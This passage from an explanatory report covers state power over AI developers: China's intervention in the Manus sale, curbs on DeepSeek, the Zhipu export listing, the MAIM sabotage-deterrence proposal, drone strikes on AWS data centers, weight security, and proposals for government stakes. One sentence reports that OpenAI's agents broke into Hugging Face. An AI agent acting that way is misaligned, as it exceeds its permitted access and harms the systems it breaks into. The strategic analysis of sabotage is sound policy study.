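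The valuation is twice what Meta was reported to have paid, but Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute cautioned against comparing a figure on paper with a cash sale. The 17 jobs Manus advertised that day were all in Beijing, and it was preparing a product for the Chinese market, which it had left a year earlier. Its overseas business still has a Singapore headquarters with just over 100 employees, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026). Stefanie Kam, a researcher in Singapore, described the outcome as a restructuring that tied the company more closely to Beijing.

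### How closely Beijing watches DeepSeek

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund based in Zhejiang province. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that rivaled leading American ones at an apparently much lower cost. The next month its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a public meeting with President Xi Jinping. Official pressure on the company is harder to document, because nearly all the reporting relies on unnamed sources.

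Osawa and Liu's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* reported in early 2025 that company executives had forbidden some research staff to travel abroad freely. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* reported that High-Flyer held key employees' passports. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* noted that it was then unclear whether the company or the authorities had imposed the limits.

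By May 2026, Bloomberg's sources were describing a government policy that required leading AI staff at private firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, to get official approval before going abroad. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, the report carried by The Straits Times, said officials selected people for their importance to the country, regardless of rank. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials extended the requirement in September to the spouses and children of some executives. The companies and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions in May. Repeated reports over 18 months make some restriction very likely, but the number of people it covers is not publicly known.

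Officials also seem to influence who can invest in DeepSeek. Osawa and Liu's sources said that Zhejiang's government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders. It is unclear whether the screening continues. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 DeepSeek was seeking more money at a valuation above the roughly $50 billion of its first funding round, and was preparing to go public.

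The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei processors. After persistent technical problems, the company went back to Nvidia chips for training. President Trump has since said that Beijing mostly refuses to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 because "they want to develop their own," as quoted in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. Trump wanted to promote these sales, so he was not a neutral source. But if both accounts are right, DeepSeek has faced American limits on which chips it can buy and Chinese pressure not to buy the ones still available.

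DeepSeek's foreign business also depends on Beijing. In October 2026 a social media account linked to the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had cleared China's AI export controls for overseas use (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The account told AI companies they could carry on selling "as usual." This report is better evidence of official control than the anonymous ones because it came from state media, though it was also meant to reassure.

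### Bans, privacy inquiries and claims of copying

DeepSeek's app sends users' data to servers in China, where a 2017 law obliges organizations to assist with intelligence work. Most of the measures against DeepSeek abroad are on the public record. In February 2025 Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems and devices. Taiwan, several South Korean ministries and parts of the US government also restricted its official use.

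Privacy regulators gave more detail about what DeepSeek had done wrong. In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority asked the company what data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority rejected that answer and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. In June, Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it transferred data to China.

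DeepSeek responded better to South Korea's regulator. It suspended new downloads there in February 2025 and resumed them in April after changing its privacy terms. The regulator had found that DeepSeek sent users' prompts without their consent to a company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek could satisfy this complaint by changing its practices, but it can do little about a ban based on what Beijing might one day order it to do.

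None of these measures stops people from using the model itself. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a company in Milan or Sydney can run the model on its own servers without sending data to China. Banning the app addresses privacy, which was the regulators' main concern, but not hidden flaws in the weights.

American competitors accuse DeepSeek of copying their models through distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of this. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek and more than 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek has said that the web pages it used for training contained some text written by OpenAI's models, but that it did not deliberately copy them. No court has tested these claims, and the accusers hold the account records that could prove them.

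According to InternetUA, which cited Gizmodo, China's internet regulator has been examining whether DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot, passed their users' prompts to Claude. If the report is right, Chinese officials fear that DeepSeek is giving Chinese data to the same American companies that fear it is taking their technology.

### What the Zhipu listing stopped

As of early 2026, the US Commerce Department had not put DeepSeek on the Entity List, its list of foreign organizations that suppliers need a license to deal with. It had listed another Chinese developer, Zhipu, in January 2025, saying that Zhipu's AI research helped modernize China's military.

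After that, anyone who wanted to send Zhipu an item covered by American export rules needed a license, which officials would refuse by default. The requirement applies to ordinary servers and licensed software as well as advanced chips, and it covers foreign suppliers, such as a distributor in Malaysia, as well as American ones.

The listing did not freeze Zhipu's money, forbid Americans to use its models, or generally stop it from renting chips in other people's data centers. The Commerce Department began to close that last gap with its chip rule of November 2026. Zhipu called the decision factually baseless and said it would not seriously affect its business. It kept releasing models, and a year later it raised more than $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong. Its results show that a developer with a large home market can survive a listing, though Zhipu might have built better models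 with the chips it was denied.

### What the founders could do about it

Anthropic could make the Pentagon defend its decision in court, but the founders of Manus could not do the same in China because Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes security-review decisions final and bars both appeals and lawsuits. Chambers argues that a company's real chance comes earlier, when it can explain itself, change the deal or accept conditions. That chance is useful only if officials disclose their concerns, and nobody has said publicly whether they did so with Manus.

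Chambers compares the case with TikTok, which the US government ordered its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell. ByteDance lost in the Supreme Court in January 2025, but it had received a public explanation and a hearing, and it kept 19.9% of the new American venture. Other Chinese companies have won in American courts. In 2021 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon's attempt to put Xiaomi, a phone maker, on a list of Chinese military companies, and the Pentagon gave up the effort. Zhipu's position is weaker because Congress exempted export decisions from most of the usual court review. Its main remedy is to ask a committee of officials to remove it from the export-control list.

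Publicity was also riskier for Manus than for Anthropic, which published its objections on the night of the June export order. Chinese state media had criticized Manus for moving abroad to avoid regulation, and its founders had good reason to keep quiet while they waited for permission to leave the country. People close to the company told Lianhe Zaobao that it chose to say little in public and concentrate on its product. No Chinese legislator is known to have questioned the Manus decision, whereas four members of Congress had demanded an explanation of the Fable order within a week.

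Beijing has worked harder to restrict leaving the country than any other remedy. Under regulations that took effect on September 15, 2026, officials can bar citizens from going abroad for six months to three years if they have endangered national security while overseas, according to the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026). The ban starts when the person comes home. The regulations came too late to explain the treatment of Xiao and Ji, but they could make the next founder hesitate to answer a summons. Washington has occasionally considered similar measures, as when General Groves tried to intern Szilard, but Amodei was free to travel throughout his dispute with the Pentagon.

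Xiao and Ji still had some leverage. Beijing wanted Manus to succeed, and the company would have been worth little to Tencent if its best people had resigned. That may be why the founders got new money and, eventually, permission to travel.

### Why moving to Singapore did not work

Manus moved its headquarters, staff and commercial operations to Singapore, but its founders were still Chinese citizens, its research had begun in Beijing, and its Chinese investors were still tied to their other businesses. Beijing could therefore put pressure on the people who controlled the Singapore company without needing to control the company itself.

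Some companies can solve this problem by dropping part of the deal. In late 2026 Chinese authorities blocked Japan's SoftBank from buying the robotics business of the Swiss company ABB because the deal included operations in China. Lianhe Zaobao reported that the two companies were considering leaving those operations out. But Manus had already closed its Chinese service, and all that remained of its Chinese side was the team and knowledge that Meta wanted to buy.

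A team that leaves China before it builds anything has a better chance of avoiding a review, because officials would have no early research or Beijing company with which to justify one. Its members would still have to worry about family at home. Bloomberg observed that travel controls may push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers, which would deprive China of the talent it is trying to keep.

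An American lab would find it hard to move abroad for similar reasons. It could register in London in a week, but its researchers, investors and rented data centers would still be largely American, and US export law could apply to the technology it took with it. The new host government would also have its own demands. Manus was registered in Singapore, but because it had American investment and Chinese origins, the US Treasury still examined Benchmark's investment and China later reviewed the sale to Meta.

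## Sabotage by a rival state: the 2025 proposal and the threat to data centers

Beijing could undo the sale of Manus because it had power over the founders and investors, which it lacks over OpenAI and Anthropic. A government that fears a foreign developer can ban its products at home, as several did with DeepSeek, but the developer can keep building models. If officials believe the next model threatens their country's survival, they may consider sabotage. The developer cannot sue to stop an attack and may get no warning of it.

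*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, centers on sabotage by rival states (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which supplies training data to AI developers. The paper argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. Since every government would expect this, none would make an all-out attempt to build superintelligence. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

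MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence, because a state threatens to sabotage a country that has attacked nobody rather than to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) instead compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. It treats a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defense.

### Steps of escalation, and what they require

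A rival would start with covert sabotage and move on to open cyberattacks if that failed. Physical attacks on data centers would come next, and the last step would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the other side chances to back down and lets the attacker learn whether a mild measure is enough.

For the threat to work, the rival must be able to see how far a project has come. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect governments to rely on spying at first and later to agree on inspections and ways of verifying where chips are. The rival must also be able to reach the facilities. Frontier data centers are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat, and the proposal calls for building new ones in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Finally, the government behind the project must believe that its rival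 is able and willing to attack.

### When an attack would make sense

A government considering an attack has to weigh what it might prevent against what it might start. Suppose it believes that a foreign project has a chance *p* of giving the other country dominance, and that an attack would lower this chance to *q*. Let *L* be the harm it would suffer from being dominated, *C* the direct cost of attacking, *r* the added risk of war, and *W* the harm a war would do. It gains from attacking if

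(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C* + *r* × *W*

In an example with invented numbers, officials put *p* at 30% and think an attack would cut it to 15%. They score domination and war at 1,000 points of harm each and the attack's direct harm at 20 points, and they put the risk of war at 8%. The attack would prevent 150 points of expected harm (15% of 1,000) and cause 100 (20 plus 8% of 1,000), so it looks worthwhile. But if the developer could recover quickly, so that *p* fell only to 25%, the attack would prevent just 50 points and the officials should hold back. They should also hold back if a war would be twice as bad as domination, because the attack would then cause 180 points of expected harm. Leaders would be guessing at all of these numbers, and the harm of a nuclear war is hard to put on any scale.

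Deterrence also depends on how the threatened country responds. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organization RAND, pointed out that a country that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it might as well continue and hope the project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still push the country toward less risky methods and make it spend money on protection. That would slow a race, but it falls well short of the "assured" malfunction in the proposal's name.

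In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney put rough odds on the whole sequence, with China as the attacker and the United States as the target. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would act strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these come to about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgment, but they show how a plausible argument with three uncertain steps can be less likely than not to hold.

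### How much a rival can see

Satellites can find a large data center but can't show what it is computing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and buildings are an unreliable guide to progress because a new algorithm can matter as much as they do. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years.

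Arnold worries that American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or that they might miss a real breakthrough. In the invented example, if the true danger were 6% and an attack halved it, the attack would prevent only 30 points of harm while causing 100. Officials who believed the danger was 30% would go ahead, because they would expect the attack to prevent 150. Even developers can misjudge what is happening in their own data centers. OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know less than the developer.

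Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage gives governments a reason to accept inspections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, finds this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI points out that a government must know when a rival has gone too far before it can threaten an attack, and it may not know that without the inspections that the threat was supposed to secure. The only solution MIRI sees is to threaten something other than the AI project, which looks much more like blackmail.

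### What survives an attack

A developer saves its progress during training and can keep copies of its weights in several places. If someone corrupts a training run or destroys the data center, the developer can restart from the last good copy. MIRI cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but never stopped either. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a country can rebuild a data center or move the training elsewhere.

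The know-how is even harder to destroy. A later RAND report notes that the techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. This makes them hard to protect from theft, but it also means they would survive the loss of a building.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer about hardware. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, and the supply chain is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Without chips, a developer can't do much with copies of the weights to train a successor. But this only shows that an attack could delay the developer. Whether delay is enough depends on whether the attacker can use the time to catch up or reach an agreement.

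### Vague limits and the temptation to strike early

The proposal's clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. Wildeford and Delaney think a developer could approach that line so gradually that no single step would justify an attack. MIRI thinks the line comes too late, because a system that can do all AI research might improve too fast for anyone to respond. MIRI would prefer limits on chip manufacturing or on the concentration of computing power, which are easier to monitor.

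According to Hendrycks and Khoja, in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact limits. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because everyone can recognize a failed power grid, but two governments might honestly disagree about whether a lab's research still involves people.

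Hardening a project creates a different danger. In the invented example, an attack today is worth 150 points. If the developer is about to spread its computing over more sites, and an attack next year would be worth only 50, the rival has a reason to attack now. Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers describes how each side could come to plan a first strike because it expects the other to strike first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

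Hendrycks and his co-authors advise governments against hardening data centers in ways a rival might see as a drastic escalation. Some RAND researchers recommend nearly the opposite. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough that an attack would achieve little. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* would add mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience also protects against criminals and accidents, but a government would have to build it without frightening its rival into acting first.

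### Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. They hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a nearby explosion damaged the third, in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centers, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

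Amazon divides each region into zones with separate power and cooling so that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. Fire and the water used to put it out did further damage. Banks, payment firms and the ride-hailing service Careem reported disruptions.

AI development does not appear to have been the reason for the attacks on the AWS data centers. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military work there. AWS would not comment on that claim. An Air Force contractor said that sensitive government workloads stay in facilities inside the United States, although some contractors' data might have been affected. Early on, Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Iran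 had meant to hit Amazon at all. The damaged sites were cloud-computing facilities, which tend to be much smaller than AI data centers. Because Iran was already at war, the attack provides little evidence about whether a government would start a war to stop an AI project.

The Iranian strikes on data centers in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain show how much damage a fairly cheap weapon can do. More than six months later, the damaged facilities were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers' data was permanently lost. A developer that kept its only copy of a model in one region could lose it the same way, though keeping a copy in another country is an easy precaution.

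The larger effect on AI may be on where companies build. The Emirates had announced a five-gigawatt complex near Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI planned to use one gigawatt. By September OpenAI had still not signed a lease, according to people familiar with the matter. They did not say that the war was the cause, but each gigawatt of AI computing costs at least $50 billion, a large investment to risk within 200 miles of Iran. Emirati officials have talked about building data centers underground and placing drone defenses nearby, which would make the sites harder to attack and weaken the threat behind MAIM there.

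### Why a company cannot keep out the best attackers alone

A rival may prefer to steal a model, because theft gives it something to use. In a reply to Wildeford and Delaney, a defender of the MAIM paper counted theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the other country's lead.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, examines how to prevent such thefts. It identifies 38 ways to attack, sorts attackers by ability from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state agencies, and defines five levels of security. A lab at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 3 can cope with organized cybercriminals or some dishonest insiders. Level 5 is for a developer that is a top-priority target of one of the world's best intelligence agencies.

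AI companies do not state their security levels publicly, according to a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most of them at level 2 or 3 and estimates that level 5 could take five years of research and a massive investment. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which turns RAND's top level into 43 specific requirements, aims for 2028 or 2029. The standard begins with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to plan. A lab that decided today to resist the best attackers would therefore train several more generations of models before it was ready.

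Money is only part of the difficulty. A foreign agency can recruit an engineer, threaten the engineer's family, or tamper with equipment before it reaches the lab. A company can check references and inspect its servers, but it cannot read classified reports on who is attacking it, use the government's powers to catch spies, threaten another country with retaliation, or shoot down a missile. A lab that pays for security while its competitors do not will also fall behind them. A later essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), by some of the researchers behind the RAND study, proposes a national effort to bring American AI systems up to level 5.

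That effort would conflict with MAIM, which works better if rivals can look inside each other's projects. Delaney lists *not* pursuing level 5 among the policies a supporter of MAIM might choose. A developer could reasonably refuse to stay easy to hack for the sake of world stability, because criminals could also exploit a weakness left open for Chinese intelligence. Still, its government might one day ask it to admit inspectors.

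A developer that needs its government's protection has to give up some control in return. Officials will want to vet the staff who receive secret warnings and to have a say in where the data centers they defend are built. They could also withdraw their help during a dispute. Anthropic spent much of 2026 fighting the Pentagon in court, yet the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, is one of the few organizations with the expertise to help protect Claude's weights from a foreign state. Because developers depend on the government for protection, some people conclude that it should bring frontier development into a single national project.

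## Proposals for state ownership or control of AI developers

Fear of foreign spies is one reason for wanting a national project. Some writers give another, arguing that no government can let a private company own a technology powerful enough to challenge the government, however well the company guards its models. In 2026 American politicians also proposed public stakes in AI developers, mostly so that ordinary people would share the profits. These aims are separate, because a government can collect dividends without controlling a lab and doesn't need shares to control one.

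### The argument from the monopoly on force

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a project whose AI improves so quickly that its owners gain a "decisive strategic advantage," enough to dominate the world. He thought a government would probably try to nationalize any such project on its territory once officials believed it was close to success, and that a powerful state might also steal or destroy a project abroad.

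In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that a US government AI project would be under way by some point between late 2026 and 2028. He argued that no startup could keep out Chinese spies on its own, and that commercial rivalry would push labs to skimp on safety just when mistakes became most dangerous. He also thought a chief executive in sole command of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government.

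The technology analyst Ben Thompson applied the argument to Anthropic days after the Pentagon broke with the company. His Stratechery article *Anthropic and Alignment* begins with Dario Amodei's remark that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." If AI matters that much, Thompson reasoned, a company that builds it and sets terms for the armed forces is building a power base that could rival them. He thought that either Anthropic would leave the final say to Congress and the president, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei. Thompson did not want Anthropic destroyed, and he thought Pete Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with it went beyond the law.

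The economics writer Noah Smith, a friend of Amodei's, reluctantly agreed. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, he argued that a state needs a monopoly on force because it cannot make laws or protect anyone if a private militia can defeat its army. Americans may own guns, but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working cannon. Smith thought the same logic would apply to AI once it seemed likely to become a weapon of mass destruction.

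The conclusion that the state will take over the leading developers depends on three premises:

1. Advanced AI will give whoever controls it enough power to defeat or defy a state.
2. Officials will recognize this while they can still act.
3. A state can control such a technology only by owning it.

### How decisive AI is, and whether officials would notice

Thompson accepts that today's models don't rival the US military, so his case depends on a forecast. He also takes Amodei's comparison too literally, because someone can believe that American chips would dangerously strengthen China without believing that Claude is already a weapon. Most people use Claude to write software or do office work, and Smith admits that societies tolerate some dangerous machines, such as cars, because they are so useful.

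The size of a company's lead matters at least as much as the power of its model. A company only a few months ahead of free software can do little to threaten a state, especially while it rents its servers and relies on the state's police. Aschenbrenner expects the lead to matter much more once AI systems do most AI research, when he thinks a few months could decide a war. Smith adds that several companies with superintelligence would be no more acceptable to a government than one, since each would resemble a warlord. The first premise could therefore come true, but only if a lab can turn its lead into real force before rivals copy the model or officials cut off its electricity.

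Bostrom wrote in 2014 that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to respond as it did to Covid, ignoring the danger until it was close and then spending trillions of dollars within weeks. He also points to the slow start of the atomic bomb project, when Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 and American officials ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible.

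Officials in 2026 were paying far more attention than officials had in 1940. They tested models before release, and in June they shut two of them down within days of a reported jailbreak. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China had called for a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, but by December 2026 the government had announced no such program. Even an attentive government can take over a lab at the wrong time. If it acts too early, it may drive away the people who would have made the breakthrough, and if it waits for proof, the lab may already have the power that officials feared.

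### Control without ownership

The third premise is the weakest. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline in June with only a letter to Anthropic. Aschenbrenner himself doubts that the state must literally nationalize the labs. He thinks they could work with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the Pentagon, or could enter a joint venture with the government and cloud providers more or less "voluntarily." He notes that private companies already make parts for American nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one.

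Owning an AI developer can also give a government less control than it expects. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard asks whether coercion would work on a business that depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the skills that staff have but never write down. A government that seized OpenAI would get its weights and computing contracts, but it might lose the researchers who could train the next model.

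Thompson's choice between submission and destruction therefore leaves out most of the ways governments deal with powerful industries, including licensing, inspection and ordinary contract law. He nearly concedes this when he calls for new laws and stronger oversight to deal with AI surveillance. The blogger John Gruber (2026) similarly wrote that Congress was missing from the dispute, though he agreed with Thompson that elected leaders should set defense policy. The journalist Nilay Patel, quoted in the same post, read Thompson's essay as an argument for fascism.

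Patel's reading is harsh, but Thompson invites it by arguing from power alone. Thompson sets aside the democratic argument of Palmer Luckey, founder of the arms maker Anduril, that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Luckey's argument is better because it explains why the state should win and limits what the state may do. A president who punishes a company for its speech, as Judge Lin found Trump did, cannot justify it by pointing to his election.

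### Four proposals from 2026

Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested public ownership before most politicians did. The Miami Herald reported that, according to a person who spoke to a news agency, he had raised the idea with officials by early 2025, including the possibility that AI companies would donate shares to start a public fund. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cites a July 2026 Financial Times report that he wanted leading AI companies to give US sovereign funds 5% of their equity.

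Altman said the aim was to give Americans more of the gains from AI. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Sebastian Mallaby suspected another motive. He argued that OpenAI was losing money and that a government stake would signal to investors that contracts would follow. Mallaby was speculating, but the signal would be useful to a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

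President Trump told reporters on June 5 that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026) attributed his interest mainly to profit. He had not decided how large the stakes should be or what to do with them, and his advisers disagreed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund like Norway's, Fortune (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares into "Trump accounts," savings accounts for children.

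On June 18, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions that harmed the public. The president would choose the members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies with other large businesses would have to split off their AI operations. The tax would apply to any AI company whose annual AI sales reached $200 million, including companies founded later, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it.

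The journalist Spencer Ackerman has made the case for going all the way to nationalization.

Of these proposals, only Sanders's bill and full nationalization would address Thompson's worry about an independent power. A 5% shareholder can't decide whether a lab lets the army use its model. Altman's offer, and Trump's idea as far as he has described it, would mostly change who gets the money.

### Intel, and what a stake would cost

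The administration's model is its deal with the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign over his past ties to China. Days later, he announced that the government would take about 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The government paid with money that Congress had already set aside for the chip industry, mainly as grants.

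At AI developers' valuations, $8.9 billion would buy only a very small stake. In June, OpenAI hoped to go public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, according to The Financial Express, and Anthropic was seeking a valuation of more than $900 billion. The table shows what the government would pay for shares at those prices.

| Size of stake | OpenAI at $1 trillion | Anthropic at $900 billion |
|---|---|---|
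| 5%, as Altman proposed | $50 billion | $45 billion |
| 9.9%, as at Intel | $99 billion | $89 billion |
| 50%, as Sanders proposes | $500 billion | $450 billion |
| 100% | $1 trillion | $900 billion |

The money the government spent on its Intel stake would have bought less than 1% of either company. *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (Day, 2026), an essay hostile to Anthropic, puts the company's first public share sale, in November, at $81.3 billion and calls it the largest on record. Buying the same percentage of Anthropic as the government bought of Intel would cost more than that sale was worth. A buyer who wanted the whole company would normally also have to offer more than the market price.

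Altman and Sanders propose that companies give the government shares rather than sell them, so existing shareholders would bear the cost. To give the government 5% by issuing new stock, a company would have to create about 5.3 new shares for every 100 that exist. To give it half, the company would have to double the number of shares, halving every existing owner's percentage stake.

Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion, which implies that the companies it covers are worth about $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together would account for less than a seventh of that, so most of the fund would have to come from the AI businesses of larger technology companies. His office also estimates that a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. That is consistent with a total payout of $350 billion, but it is less clear where the cash would come from. The dividend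 on a half share of OpenAI worth $500 billion would be $25 billion a year, but Lichtenberg cites internal projections that OpenAI would lose $14 billion in 2026. The fund could sell shares to raise the cash, but it would then give up the votes attached to them, which Sanders wants it to use.

### Purchase, legislation and compelled contracts

Buying shares from a willing seller is legally the easiest route, but even this is in dispute. The government cannot spend money that Congress has not provided, and no leftover fund like the one used for Intel exists for AI labs. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the Intel stake argue that only Congress can authorize the president to make the government part-owner of a public company. A House bill would give the administration's investments a legal framework after the fact, CFR reports. Trump said in November that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but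 worried about insider-trading law, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

If Congress required companies to issue shares, as Sanders proposes, shareholders would almost certainly sue. They could argue that the measure seizes property, or that it is a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The government would answer that Congress has broad power to tax and that a tax does not become a seizure just because companies pay it in stock.

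Compelling a developer to accept contracts does not change who owns it. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use on Anthropic, lets the president direct the supply of scarce materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) observes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a president might use it to claim so much computing power that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model, even though shareholders would still own the labs. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

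### Seizure, and the steel mills case

In April 1952, with the United States at war in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman argued that soldiers needed the steel and that the Constitution gave him the power to act. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. Truman returned the mills, and the workers struck for about seven weeks.

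Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on one by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. Jackson sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done:

- If Congress has authorized the action, the president's power is at its greatest, because he has his own authority and everything Congress can delegate.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight," where the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
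- If Congress has opposed the action, his power is at its "lowest ebb," and he can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group, because Congress had passed laws on when the government could take property and Truman had not followed them. One of these laws, the Defense Production Act, then included a power to requisition property, but the government's lawyers said its procedure was too slow for the emergency.

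A president who seized an AI lab today would probably face a similar problem. Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953 and has since written detailed laws on procurement, exports and defense orders, none of which mentions taking over an AI company. A court could conclude that Congress wanted officials to use those milder powers. The president's lawyers would reply that Congress has never considered superintelligence, which would move the case into the twilight zone. They might also rely on a surviving provision of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a defense order for "articles or materials." A data center might count as a plant, but it is harder to argue that a trained model is an article or material.

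*Youngstown* is encouraging for developers because the Court ruled against a president in wartime, less than two months after he acted. But the steel companies had a stronger position than Anthropic did in appealing its exclusion by the Pentagon, because they were challenging a power that Congress had not granted. Anthropic was disputing how far a granted power reached, and judges are more willing to defer to the government on that question.

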